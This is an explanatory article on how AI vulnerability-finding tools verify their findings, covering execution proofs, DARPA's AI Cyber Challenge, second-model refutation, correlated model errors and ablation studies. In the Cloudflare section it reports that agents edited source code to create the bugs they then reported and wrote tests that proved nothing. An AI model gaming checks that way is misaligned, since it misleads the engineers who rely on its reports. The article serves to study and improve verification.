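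The fixed rules caught most of the insecure cases, and the judge caught nearly all the rest. Execution also raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 61% when it read the code to 88% when it read a record of what the code did. Newer models may judge source code better, so the size of that gap is probably out of date. Le and colleagues say they wrote the detectors from public definitions of each weakness and didn't adjust them to the benchmark, which makes the high scores more credible.

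However, about half the cases in this test were insecure. If 1% were, only 27% of the full verifier's reports would be correct. Repeated probing could add more false alarms, since FALCON flags a program if it judges any one trace insecure. If each of 15 probes had an independent 2.7% chance of a false alarm, FALCON would flag a secure program about a third of the time. The errors probably cluster on particular tasks, which would make the true rate lower.

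### Machine-scored proofs in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of confirmation by execution was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the competition's records and the finalists' code. Some of them had organised the competition or competed in it. Seven of the 42 semifinal teams reached the final, where they ran their systems for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The challenges came from real C and Java projects, including curl, and the organisers had planted most of the vulnerabilities.

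DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counts something as a vulnerability only if it "enables a harness-reachable crash". A *harness* is a small program that passes input to one part of the software. To claim a vulnerability, a system submitted an input meant to trigger the crash, the name of the harness, and the build settings, including any sanitizer. The organisers' computers then ran the input and rejected it if the crash didn't reliably recur. According to *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), a post by the finalist Trail of Bits, a system could score with either a crash or a sanitizer report.

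A proof earned up to two points, and a fix up to six. Both values fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. To discourage guessing, DARPA multiplied each challenge score by an accuracy factor, where *r* is the share of a team's counted submissions that were accurate:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 50% lost about 6% of its score and one with 40% lost about 13%. This is lenient compared with the extra work for a maintainer who has to investigate one false report for every true one. The penalty still affected the ranking, since Theori came third but would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits without it.

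Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Axios reported that the finalists together found 77% of 70 planted bugs, patched 61% and discovered 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers hadn't planted. Zhang and colleagues instead count 63 known vulnerabilities in the scored challenges and 25 newly discovered ones.

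Language models don't account for all of these results. Zhang and colleagues also ran a conventional fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of altered inputs, on the same challenges under favourable conditions. It found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer missed, which the researchers attribute mostly to language models. Triggering some of these required input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which random changes rarely produce.

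The competition also showed how a verifier can fail to confirm real findings. One planted bug crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran theirs only once and threw away valid proofs. Another bug, in the video decoder dav1d, occurred when a number was too large for the space reserved for it. The most common memory-error detector doesn't check for that mistake, and only Trail of Bits used one that does.

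Other losses came from trying to remove duplicate proofs. Many different inputs can trigger the same bug, so the systems tried to submit only one proof per bug. In shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship, five separate bugs were in one function and differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as duplicates. A security tool that merges such findings could leave four of the five weaknesses unreported, even though every proof worked.

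### What a run leaves open

A failed proof doesn't show that the code is safe. The competition tested this indirectly by asking teams to identify which of 13 alerts were real; eight were real and five were false. Three teams relied mainly on proofs. They could confirm an alert with a matching crash, but they couldn't reject one for lack of a crash, because they might not have found the right input. Zhang and colleagues report that two of these teams made eight judgments between them, all correct. The third, Team Atlanta, also made eight but matched its crashes to two false alerts. Two teams that had a model judge the alerts gave more answers and made more mistakes, with 10 and 9 correct out of 13. Thirteen alerts are too few to rank the methods, but the results fit what proofs and model judgments can each establish.

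FALCON's results also depend on how many probes the attacker writes. FALCON flagged 20% of the programs when Le and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for one probe per task, and 40% when they asked for 10 to 20. Some of the increase may be false alarms, but many programs that looked secure after one probe probably weren't. In a separate experiment on 186 tasks in real Python projects, coding agents revised their code after FALCON tested it. With GPT-5.4, the share that met the benchmark's security standard rose only from 20% to 25%. The attacker may have missed the remaining weaknesses, or the agent may have failed to fix them.

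A test written by a model may also fail to test the target properly. FALCON rejected 11.4% of the 24,515 probes in those projects because they had replaced the target, never reached it or produced the evidence themselves. Without such a check, a verifier could mistake any of these probes for a successful attack or defence.

Even a test that reaches the target can check for the wrong result. Le and colleagues compared FALCON with a version in which the attacker also wrote the expected output. A coding model revised its programs over five rounds of feedback from each version, and separate hidden tests measured the share of programs that both worked and were secure. With FALCON, that share rose from 61% to 87%. When the attacker wrote the expected output, the share of programs that passed its tests rose by 11.8 percentage points, but the share that passed the hidden tests fell by 1.7 points.

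A real crash may not be a security vulnerability. A harness can call a function with input that the complete program would block, in which case no attacker can trigger the crash. DARPA excluded one such case by giving no points for proofs that only exposed a fault in the harness. The curl maintainers faced the broader problem of bugs that are real but not vulnerabilities, and classed most of one scanner's reports as ordinary bugs.

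Planted secrets have the same limitation. Dolan-Gavitt points out that many home storage devices are designed to let users read any file on them through a web page. An agent that retrieves a planted file from one of these devices passes the test, even though the device is working as intended.

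## Using a second model to disprove the first

Running the code can't settle every candidate, so several tools also use a second language model, which they tell to prove the candidate wrong.

In the invented bookshop, suppose the first model reports that customers may be able to read other people's orders by changing the number in the page's address, because it found no check on who is asking in the order page's code. The second model, the verifier, looks for anything that would make the claim false, such as a permission check that runs before every page on the site. If it finds anything, it rejects the candidate and cites the file and line. Otherwise, the candidate moves on.

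The verifier has no function for filing its own findings. Without this limit, it could start reporting new findings instead of checking existing ones, as Xiong and Zhang's agent did, and nothing would check the new ones.

Instructing the second model to disprove a candidate counters models' tendency to agree. Abhinav Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* cites a measurement by Jain and colleagues, in which models acting as judges accepted 96% of valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. The instruction also creates a risk that the verifier will reject real weaknesses. Surviving this check is weaker evidence than a working proof of concept, because the verifier may have overlooked why the candidate is false.

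### What makes the second model independent

Giving the verifier a fresh context is the easiest way to make its mistakes differ from the proposer's. A model's context is the text it works from, including its instructions, the code it has read and its own earlier output. If a model checks a candidate in the session that produced it, that context includes its own conclusion. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites Tsui's tests of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work. The models caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. A new session that presents the claim as another party's work may therefore help even with the same model.

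A further step is to hide the proposer's argument from the reviewer, because a reviewer who reads a persuasive argument is drawn to the lines that support it. In the first stage of Agarwal's method, one agent argues that a candidate finding is real, and two agents that see only the claim try to refute it. In the second stage, three agents try to refute the candidate. One sees everything written so far, one sees only the claim, and one, a stronger model, sees a selective summary.

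In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, an encryption library, three agents read the same specification and all put the bytes of a value in the wrong order. A stronger model that started without their conclusions found the mistake. Because it differed from the three agents in both strength and context, it is unclear which difference helped.

The verifier can also be a different model. Most of Agarwal's agents were versions of Claude, and a model from another developer reviewed the candidates that had passed the earlier stages. It received only a short summary and the places in the code to start from. It rejected about five of those candidates.

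Giving the second model different evidence probably helps most. In the OpenSSL case, more than 80 agents endorsed a flaw that did not exist, including ten assigned specifically to review it. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker send altered messages and learn from OpenSSL's responses which ones decrypted into a valid format. The agents all assumed that a valid format would yield the real key. But an altered message that decrypts into a valid format yields a wrong key, which fails the next check, so OpenSSL responds as it does to an invalid format. Another agent compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases and saw identical responses to the two that produced wrong keys. Agarwal then required a practical test before disclosure.

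Agarwal used the method for 31 days on seven targets and rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. That rate doesn't show how many of the rejections were correct. He assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, and the numbers don't fit together well. The first stage removed about 63% of the candidates and the second about 42% of the rest, which would leave 37. Only 36 survived, which leaves little room for the five that the other developer's model rejected. He didn't measure recall or test the method with individual parts removed.

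The reviewers wrongly rejected at least one flaw. They unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, assigned to search for other input dimensions, found a 4.8 KB trigger. The flaw later received a public vulnerability number. A person had to override the rejection because the method cannot revive a candidate automatically.

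### Cloudflare's pipeline

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a much larger system, which the company runs on its own software. Three agents first study a repository and describe its architecture and the ways an attacker might get in. Other agents, called hunters, then each look for one class of attack. They can compile pieces of the code and try to crash them in an isolated environment.

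To file a candidate, a hunter must fill in an output form that first asks who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses or which assumption it breaks. According to Cloudflare, this requirement eliminates empty findings, such as a warning that a user with permission to write to the database can write to the database.

Cloudflare also requires each confirmed finding to include a proof of concept, written as a test that runs on the original code. It introduced this rule because agents would edit the source code to make their attack work and then report the bug they had created. Some agents wrote tests that proved nothing, such as one showing that a function for running commands runs commands. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof as fake, although its figures include a group of plausible candidates that need manual reproduction.

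A conventional program then verifies that the cited files and paths exist, and that the test and the proposed patch are valid code. This takes little compute and catches invented references before another model reviews them. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a similar order, with checks that become stricter as the amount of code under analysis shrinks.

Next, a separate agent, the validator, tries to disprove the candidate. It works in isolation and can't file findings. Cloudflare found that a hunter allowed to check its own output confidently validates everything. But the validator appears to run on the same model as the hunters, because Cloudflare uses one model for the whole discovery system and a different one for the system that follows.

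The second system first looks for duplicates. Conventional code compares details such as affected files and functions to shortlist possible matches, and an agent decides whether one fix would resolve several of them. Another agent then judges whether the weakness matters in practice. It checks whether the bug is still in the latest code and searches Cloudflare's configuration, internal wiki and tickets to learn whether an attacker could reach it in the running service. This gives the second model evidence that the hunters may not have had, and that evidence could matter more than the change of model.

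Finally, an agent prepares a fix on a separate branch and runs a test that should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. The agent can't merge the fix, because a person has to review the branch first.

When Cloudflare published its account in June 2026, the second system held 13,841 findings across 145 repositories, including some from another discovery tool.

| Point in the pipeline | Findings |
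|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the hunters | 20,799 |
| Survived the first system's validation | about 12,057 |
| In the second system, including the other tool's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

The first system passed 58% of its raw candidates. The other 42% include duplicates, candidates that needed manual reproduction and findings that Cloudflare sent elsewhere, so not all of them were false. In the second system, removing duplicates accounted for more than four fifths of the reduction. The second model set aside only about 14% of the distinct findings, mostly for reasons other than being false. This could mean few false findings reached it, or it accepted the same false ones as the first model. Cloudflare doesn't say how many of the 7,245 findings its engineers later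 confirmed as real, which would help show which explanation is right.

The validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11% over time. Cloudflare credits the better descriptions that hunters receive at the start, but the system also has an agent that uses validation failures to rewrite the hunters' instructions. The rejection rate would fall whether these rewrites help hunters avoid real mistakes or lead them to write candidates that this particular validator accepts.

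Cloudflare does not claim a false-negative rate, because nobody has a list of every real bug in its code. Instead, it checks whether repeated runs find new bugs, and they do. A single run of its early version found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. This gives some idea of what the hunters miss, but not of how many real weaknesses the validator rejects. Cloudflare could estimate that number without a complete list of bugs by having people investigate a random sample of the rejected candidates.

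### VulnHunter's argument against itself

Capital One, an American bank, released the open-source tool VulnHunter in July 2026. According to Capital One's *Announcing VulnHunter*, the tool starts where an attacker could send input, such as a file upload, and follows the data forward through the program. It then tests each candidate vulnerability with what the company calls a falsification engine, which searches for gaps in the attack path and conditions that would stop the attack.

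In *Capital One's Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings*, Schmalbach describes the verifier's instructions in more detail. The verifier first lists every candidate and then has to give a verdict on each, so it can't skip any. It searches the whole codebase for defences that the first agents may not have seen. It must cite a file and line as evidence to call a candidate a false positive. Candidates that survive go on to a stage that calls for a working proof of concept and a proposed fix.

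Requiring evidence for a rejection keeps a verifier from dismissing real weaknesses on a guess. The verifiers in Neo, a security-testing tool from ProjectDiscovery, instead treat every finding as false until their own tests confirm it. That rule should let through fewer false positives, but a verifier that can't build the right test will reject a real weakness. With VulnHunter's rule, a false candidate can survive because no single line of code disproves it, although the later request for a working proof gives the tool another chance to catch it.

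VulnHunter's instructions to the verifier also include the claim that about half of all candidates have historically been false positives. Schmalbach notes that the repository contains no sample or measurement to support this figure. The claim may make the verifier more sceptical, presumably as intended, but it could also lead it to wrongly reject findings in a codebase where most candidates are real.

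Capital One built VulnHunter for a single model, Claude Opus 4.8, though it says the tool could work with others. By default, the same model proposes a candidate and tries to refute it, so any independence has to come from the separate task and the wider search. Capital One says it used the tool on thousands of its own repositories and fixed vulnerabilities there. This shows that the tool runs at scale, but Capital One gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the falsification engine is right.

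### How shared mistakes cancel the benefit

In the base-rate example adapted from Dolan-Gavitt's talk, adding a second test whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's raised the share of real weaknesses on the list from about 1% to about 50%. If the two tests instead share a blind spot, the second always repeats some fraction of the first one's 9,999 false alarms and wrongly confirms about 1% of the others, while still keeping 98 of the 99 real weaknesses.

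| False alarms the second test always repeats | False alarms left | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | about 50% |
| 1% | 199 | 33% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 8% |
| 50% | about 5,050 | 2% |
| All | 9,999 | 1% |

If the second model repeats half of the first model's false alarms, the check removes thousands of entries, but 98% of those left are still false alarms. Even a shared blind spot covering 1% of the false alarms makes precision a third lower than it would be with independent tests.

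Researchers outside security have found that language models share many mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means a perfect linear relationship. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

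*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

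Choosing a second model from another developer should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture. It also found more shared errors between models that were individually accurate, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Upgrading both models could therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones harder for either model to catch in the other's work.

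These figures don't establish which row of the table applies to a security tool. The models in these studies answered the same questions, whereas a verifier has a different task from the proposer and may have different evidence. Both differences could reduce the overlap.

### Why a longer chain of checks helps less

A tool could try to make up for a weak verifier by requiring a candidate to pass several checks. Han's analysis shows why this often disappoints. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are real at the start, and let *a* be the chance that a check accepts a false one. Assume for now that no check rejects a real candidate. After *k* checks, the share of surviving candidates that are real is

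share real = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × average of *a*ᵏ)

If *a* is the same for every false candidate, the last term shrinks very quickly. With *a* at 30%, only about 0.2% of false candidates pass five checks. But *a* varies, because the verifier rejects some false candidates easily and accepts others nearly every time. The first check removes mostly the easy ones, so the false candidates that reach later checks are more likely to pass.

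Han calculated the effect for a case in which half the candidates are real, a check accepts 30% of the false ones on average, and two verdicts on the same false candidate have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Share real if mistakes are unrelated | Share real if mistakes are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
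| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two columns agree after one check, so a developer who measures only one check can't see the problem. After five checks, a developer who assumed the checks were independent would expect an error in about one of every 400 surviving candidates, but the actual rate would be about one in 20.

If some false candidates pass the verifier every time, adding more checks cannot raise precision above a certain limit. In the base-rate example, if all later tests wrongly accept the same half of the false alarms, the formula gives a limit of about 2%.

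In practice, verifiers also reject some real candidates, and Han shows that additional checks can make the surviving list worse. In his example, a check accepts 67% of real candidates and 30% of false ones on average. The share of survivors that are real rises to 78.7% after five checks but falls to 62.3% after 20. The later checks remove real candidates faster than false ones because the remaining false ones are especially likely to pass. Even at the five-check peak, only about 18% of the real candidates survive under Han's assumptions.

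Han tested the theory only on artificial data, and he knows of no one who has measured the correlation for a real proposer and its verifier. The measurement wouldn't be difficult. A developer would collect false candidates from the tool's own proposer, run the verifier twice on each, and calculate how often the two verdicts agree beyond chance. The candidates have to come from that proposer because a verifier may be good at catching mistakes in general and still miss the ones that proposer tends to make. Finding the ceiling takes more verdicts per candidate. In Han's simulations, five could barely distinguish a true blind spot from a 97% chance of error, while 50 could.

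If the correlation is high, Han recommends changing the type of model or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks. Using another developer's model doesn't guarantee independence, though. Han cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Models that trust an assurance

A verifier can also repeat mistakes in the evidence it receives. Many tools give the model notes from a static scanner, which may wrongly mark code as safe. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how models respond to such notes. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies judged functions on their own, in 16,572 audits.

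The researchers kept the code the same and changed only the notes. Some functions had no notes, while others had true notes about all the risky operations, only those the repair affected, or unrelated ones. Some vulnerable functions had a *false assurance* that a missing safety check was present, and some repaired functions had a *false alarm* that a check was missing or didn't protect the operation. A model could disprove most of these false claims by reading the function. For example, one note described line 12 as checking a value, but that line only returned an error code.

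True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. The effect of false notes depended on what they claimed. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. It correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because an alarm made it look for the check and find it.

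Liu and Gao then registered a prediction, though only internally, and tested it on seven other models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Models that called nearly everything vulnerable were hard to sway in either direction.

The models' explanations suggest a cause. By an automatic count of the wording, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked separately to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually spot a false assurance but often didn't check. This could be a particular problem for a verifier told to refute findings, because it is looking for reasons why the code is safe, and a false assurance supplies one.

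One possible remedy is to have the model judge the function before it sees the notes, then let it reconsider. On functions reserved for developing such methods, this raised accuracy by five points when all the notes were true. With false assurances, the gain was also about five points, which Liu and Gao consider small. They didn't include the method in their final test, so its benefit is uncertain.

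Instructions in the prompt were also unreliable. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions the researchers first tested, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, an increase that could be due to chance.

A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared every note with the code, then gave its verdict in response to a second request that listed the refuted notes as contradicted. During development, showing the refuted notes as false had helped more than leaving them out. In the final test, on functions set aside for it, the checking step raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. Detection by a second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, but that gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

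## What changes when the verifier is removed

A tool whose reports are mostly correct may have a good verifier, or it may have a good proposer and a verifier that adds little. Running the tool with and without the verifier, an experiment called an *ablation*, shows which. Moutesidis ran three experiments on his security-testing framework, in which a second model judges the findings and conventional code enforces its verdicts.

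### A pilot with a leading prompt

In the first test, a pilot of 15 runs, Moutesidis tried to measure what happened without a check called the critic gate, but later withdrew the comparison because the prompt contained cues about how the agent was expected to behave. Psychologists call such cues *demand characteristics*. People who can tell what an experimenter hopes to see often behave that way, and a language model trained to follow instructions could easily do the same. Any difference between the runs might have come from the wording of the prompt, so the critic gate remains untested.

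The pilot also had a grading problem. To measure precision, Moutesidis had a fresh model decide whether each finding was real, without knowing which version of the framework had produced it. The grader initially saw only a summary of the evidence, so it marked some findings as false because their proof was in a different field. This made the version with all the rules switched on look like the worst. Moutesidis caught the mistake by comparing the grades with the framework's own log, then gave the grader all the evidence stored for each finding.

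### Twenty runs with and without the stage

Moutesidis pre-registered the second experiment, fixing the design and statistical tests before the first run so that he couldn't pick whichever test gave the best result afterwards. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 attacked OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web application used for training. The agent made ten runs with the full framework and ten without the verification stage, which consists of the verifier and the code that acts on its verdicts.

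| Median per run | With the stage | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings rejected before the report | 2 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Precision of the report | 47.1% | 35.3% | 0.0087 |
| Recall, on a list of 19 known vulnerabilities | 21.1% | 15.8% | 0.158 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the stage had no effect.

Of the three differences, the one in rejections is the most certain but the least informative. The verifier's job is to reject findings, so a framework without it will reject almost none, however good or bad the verifier's judgment is. Precision is a better measure of that judgment. By the grader's count, the verifier raised the share of real findings from about a third to nearly half, though a typical report still contained more false findings than real ones.

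The median run found four of the 19 known vulnerabilities with the verifier and three without it. The difference is probably chance, since a stage that mainly rejects findings is unlikely to have found the extra one. The verifier could still be rejecting real findings. Ten runs per version is a small sample, and rejecting a real finding wouldn't change the recall figure if it was missing from Moutesidis's list, which doesn't cover every weakness in Juice Shop.

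Moutesidis also changed the prompts at run 12, and from then on both versions included the sentence forbidding the agent to alter whole database tables. The median number of rejections rose from 2 to 5 after the change in runs with the stage and stayed at 0 in runs without it. The new sentence therefore doesn't explain why the stage rejects findings, but it may have affected how many.

### Separating the verifier from the rules

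The second experiment removed both the verifier and the code behind it, so it couldn't show which had improved the reports. The third, also pre-registered, tested four versions of the framework, one for each combination of verifier on or off and fixed acceptance rules on or off. The rules can lower a severity rating, mark a finding as false, or reject a verdict that doesn't meet their conditions.

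Each version ran five times on Juice Shop and five times on VAmPI, a small practice application, for 40 runs in total. A model then graded all 561 candidates, including the 34 that the framework had rejected. The grader couldn't tell these from the rest.

| Version | Precision (median, Juice Shop) | False candidates caught | Real candidates kept | Rejected by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.0% | 1.7% | 96.2% | 0 |
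| Rules only | 31.2% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Verifier only | 44.4% | 17.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Both | 50.0% | 22.6% | 93.8% | 18 |

The fixed rules marked no findings as false in 40 runs. Apart from the verifier, only a simple filter rejected findings. It runs in every version when a finding is stored, and it did more harm than good, wrongly marking five real findings as false. The verifier restored three of them, but the versions without a verifier could not undo the filter's mistakes.

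The verifier's effect on the number of rejections was statistically significant (p = 0.004, corrected for testing two hypotheses). The precision figures are much noisier. "Rules only" scored almost nine points below "neither", although the rules had removed nothing, so chance can evidently move these medians by nearly as much as the ten points that separate "neither" from "both". The gap between "both" and "rules only", 50.0% against 31.2%, is some evidence of a real gain because it is in the same direction as the result of the 20-run study.

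Moutesidis concludes that a developer who can implement only one of the verifier and the rules should probably choose the verifier. The rules might still help keep severity ratings accurate. The experiment could not test the main rule, which stops a verifier from raising a rating without quoting evidence, because no verifier tried to do so.

### Five real findings lost

The published rates imply that the framework rejected 5 of 81 real candidates and 14 of 62 false ones with both the verifier and the rules, and 1 real candidate and 10 false ones with the verifier alone. The full design thus caught four more false candidates and lost four more real ones. These numbers are too small to attribute the extra losses to the rules, but they also give little reason to add the rules.

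Before the runs, Moutesidis had set a standard for the full design: it should keep at least 90% of the real candidates, and the data should show this with 95% confidence. It kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%. With only 81 candidates, though, a somewhat worse verifier could have done equally well by luck. The lower confidence bound *L* is the retention rate at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

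P(at least 76 of 81 kept, if the true rate is *L*) = 0.05

Solving this gives *L* = 0.875, which is below the floor of 0.90, so the design missed its standard. It could have lost three of the 81 candidates and still passed. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula suggests, because it treats the candidates as 81 independent tests when they came from ten runs on two small applications, and Moutesidis's agents tended to find several of the same kinds of weakness repeatedly.

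One of the lost findings was the real account takeover that the verifier rejected because masking had removed the words it had to quote. Moutesidis considers this fixable, but saving that finding alone would not have met the standard, since 77 of 81 gives a lower bound of about 0.89.

A verifier that can't see the evidence can mark a candidate "undecided" instead of rejecting it. Xiong and Zhang tested their alert-checking agent on C and C++ projects with some of its abilities removed. When it couldn't move between files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, but it marked all 26 alerts it newly got wrong as "unknown", so a person could still have reviewed them. Another version, which had to answer in one step, got 14 alerts wrong that the full agent had judged correctly. Twelve of these were false reports of unused variables, which the agent misjudged because it saw only the lines around the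 declaration and couldn't search for later uses. An "undecided" verdict for missing evidence would probably have kept the account takeover finding from being rejected.

### When a person repeats the grading

Moutesidis's precision and retention figures all depend on a model's grades. The agent and the grader were both Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes. He planned to have people grade the same 561 candidates but hadn't done so when he published in September 2026. He is the only author and tested his own system on practice applications. On VAmPI, nearly every reported finding was real in all four versions, so precision could differ only on Juice Shop. The agent could also see from a sentence in its configuration whether the verifier was on. Moutesidis saw no sign that this changed the agent's behaviour, but he couldn't rule it out.

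Duarte, Oke and colleagues found in *ABSENTIA* (2026) that human grading can make a gain in precision disappear. Their tool looks for broken access control, such as an invoice page that shows every user's invoices to anyone who is logged in. It lists an application's *routes*, the addresses and request types it responds to, and gives each route to an agent. The agent writes down what the route should guarantee, such as that only an invoice's owner can read it. It then looks for the code that enforces this guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee and still be accepted. If it can, it reports a finding.

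The researchers call this step *invariant falsification*. The same agent proposes the finding and does the falsifying, so the tool has no separate verifier, but the experiment still shows what requiring disproof adds. They tested the tool with the model MiniMax-2.5 on 30 published vulnerabilities in 25 open-source web applications, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge a random sample of the reports.

| Version | Known vulnerabilities found | Reports per test case | Precision, graded by a model |
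|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exploring freely | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with falsification | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

The free-roaming agent had by far the best precision but missed 27 of the 30 vulnerabilities, so precision alone can be misleading. Falsification seemed to help. It cut the number of reports by a third and raised precision by ten points without reducing recall.

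A security reviewer then graded 100 of the same findings without seeing the model's answers. Of the 73 that both the reviewer and the model treated as claims about access control, the reviewer confirmed 42% of those made with falsification and 43% of those made without it. The model had confirmed 50% and 43%, respectively. The two graders agreed on 85% of the findings, so the model wasn't a bad grader in general, but its disagreements with the reviewer were concentrated where they affected the comparison. A sample of 73 is too small to show that falsification has no effect on precision, but Duarte and colleagues accept that their reviewer didn't confirm the gain.

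If the reviewer is right, the tool also loses more real findings than the recall figure suggests, because cutting the reports by a third without changing precision removes about a third of the real findings too. Even using the model's grades, a rough calculation gives about 48 real findings per test case without falsification and 39 with it. Some of these may be repeated reports of one weakness, and the two versions ran separately, so the falsification step didn't necessarily reject the missing findings. Recall on the 30 known vulnerabilities can't show how many real findings were lost, because each test case counts only one of the many weaknesses an application may have. Moutesidis's recall figures have the same limitation. They were identical in all four versions of his framework, even though the full design had discarded five real findings.

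### False positives removed, real findings lost

Two other comparisons found that a verifier removed false positives without losing any real weaknesses. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, Wang (2026) gave 262 short C and C++ functions to three DeepSeek-V3 agents, each with a different assignment. The functions came from the Juliet Test Suite, a synthetic collection in which each vulnerable function has a repaired counterpart. Qwen3-8B, a small model from another developer, then read the code and the three reports and could overrule them.

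The other comparison is in *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026), which looks for flaws in the software that runs telecom carriers' core networks. One agent proposes candidate flaws, a second checks the code against the specification, and a third tries to build a working proof of concept.

| Comparison | False candidates removed | Real candidates lost |
|---|---|---|
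| Moutesidis, verifier and rules | 14 of 62 (23%) | 5 of 81 (6%) |
| Moutesidis, verifier only | 10 of 57 (18%) | 1 of about 90 (1%) |
| Wang | 41 of 119 (34%) | 0 of 132 |
| Carrier networks, second agent | 43 of 62 (69%) | 0 of 36 |
| Carrier networks, second and third agents | 50 of 62 (81%) | 0 of 36 |

Wang's result is less impressive than it looks because the agents' reports were so poor before verification. The agents flagged 119 of the 130 safe functions without the verifier and still flagged 78 with it. A single DeepSeek agent flagged 106, so part of the improvement only offset the false alarms that the two extra agents had added. The full system cleared eight of nine safe functions in the tests for null pointers, where a repair usually adds a visible check, but none of the 25 in the tests for use-after-free errors, excessive memory allocation and resource exhaustion. Wang attributes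 some of the verifier's success to its coming from a different model family, but the experiment didn't test a verifier from the same family.

The carrier-network result is the strongest of the group. All 36 real candidates, 15 known flaws and 21 new ones, passed both checks. If each candidate is treated as a separate test, 36 out of 36 would give a lower confidence bound of 92%, enough to meet the standard that Moutesidis's design missed. However, the first agent had overlooked seven other known flaws, which neither check could recover.

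Requiring a working proof could exclude more real flaws on other software. Given all 22 known flaws, the third agent produced valid proofs for 19, so a tool that rejected every candidate without a proof would have missed the other three. Some false candidates also passed, because the agent checked that the program crashed but not that it crashed at the claimed weakness.

Some tools with a built-in check miss many vulnerabilities. Duarte and colleagues ran several tools on the Java injection tests in the OWASP Benchmark. CodeQL detected nearly every vulnerable program but also flagged 51% of the safe ones. IRIS, which has a language model write the details of CodeQL's searches and then filter the results, flagged 20% of the safe programs but detected only 64% of the vulnerable ones. The filter may not have caused all of the drop in detection, because the model also changes what CodeQL searches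 for.

RepoAudit follows data through a program and has a validator check whether each path is possible. *RepoAudit* (2025) reports that removing the validator leaves many false paths, because the model overlooks conditions that would block them. The validator is therefore useful, but the tool still flagged only 23% of the vulnerable programs in this test, along with 4% of the safe ones.

Developers can often choose how to trade precision against recall. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), which deals with ordinary bugs instead of security weaknesses, reports that stricter checking by the model raised precision and lowered recall, while more lenient checking did the opposite. Developers can also set a policy that excludes certain kinds of findings. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes Heimdallr,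 a tool for auditing blockchain programs whose verifier discards any finding that depends on a dishonest developer or a faulty outside data source. This policy removes many far-fetched scenarios, but a customer worried about a rogue administrator would count some of the discarded findings as real.

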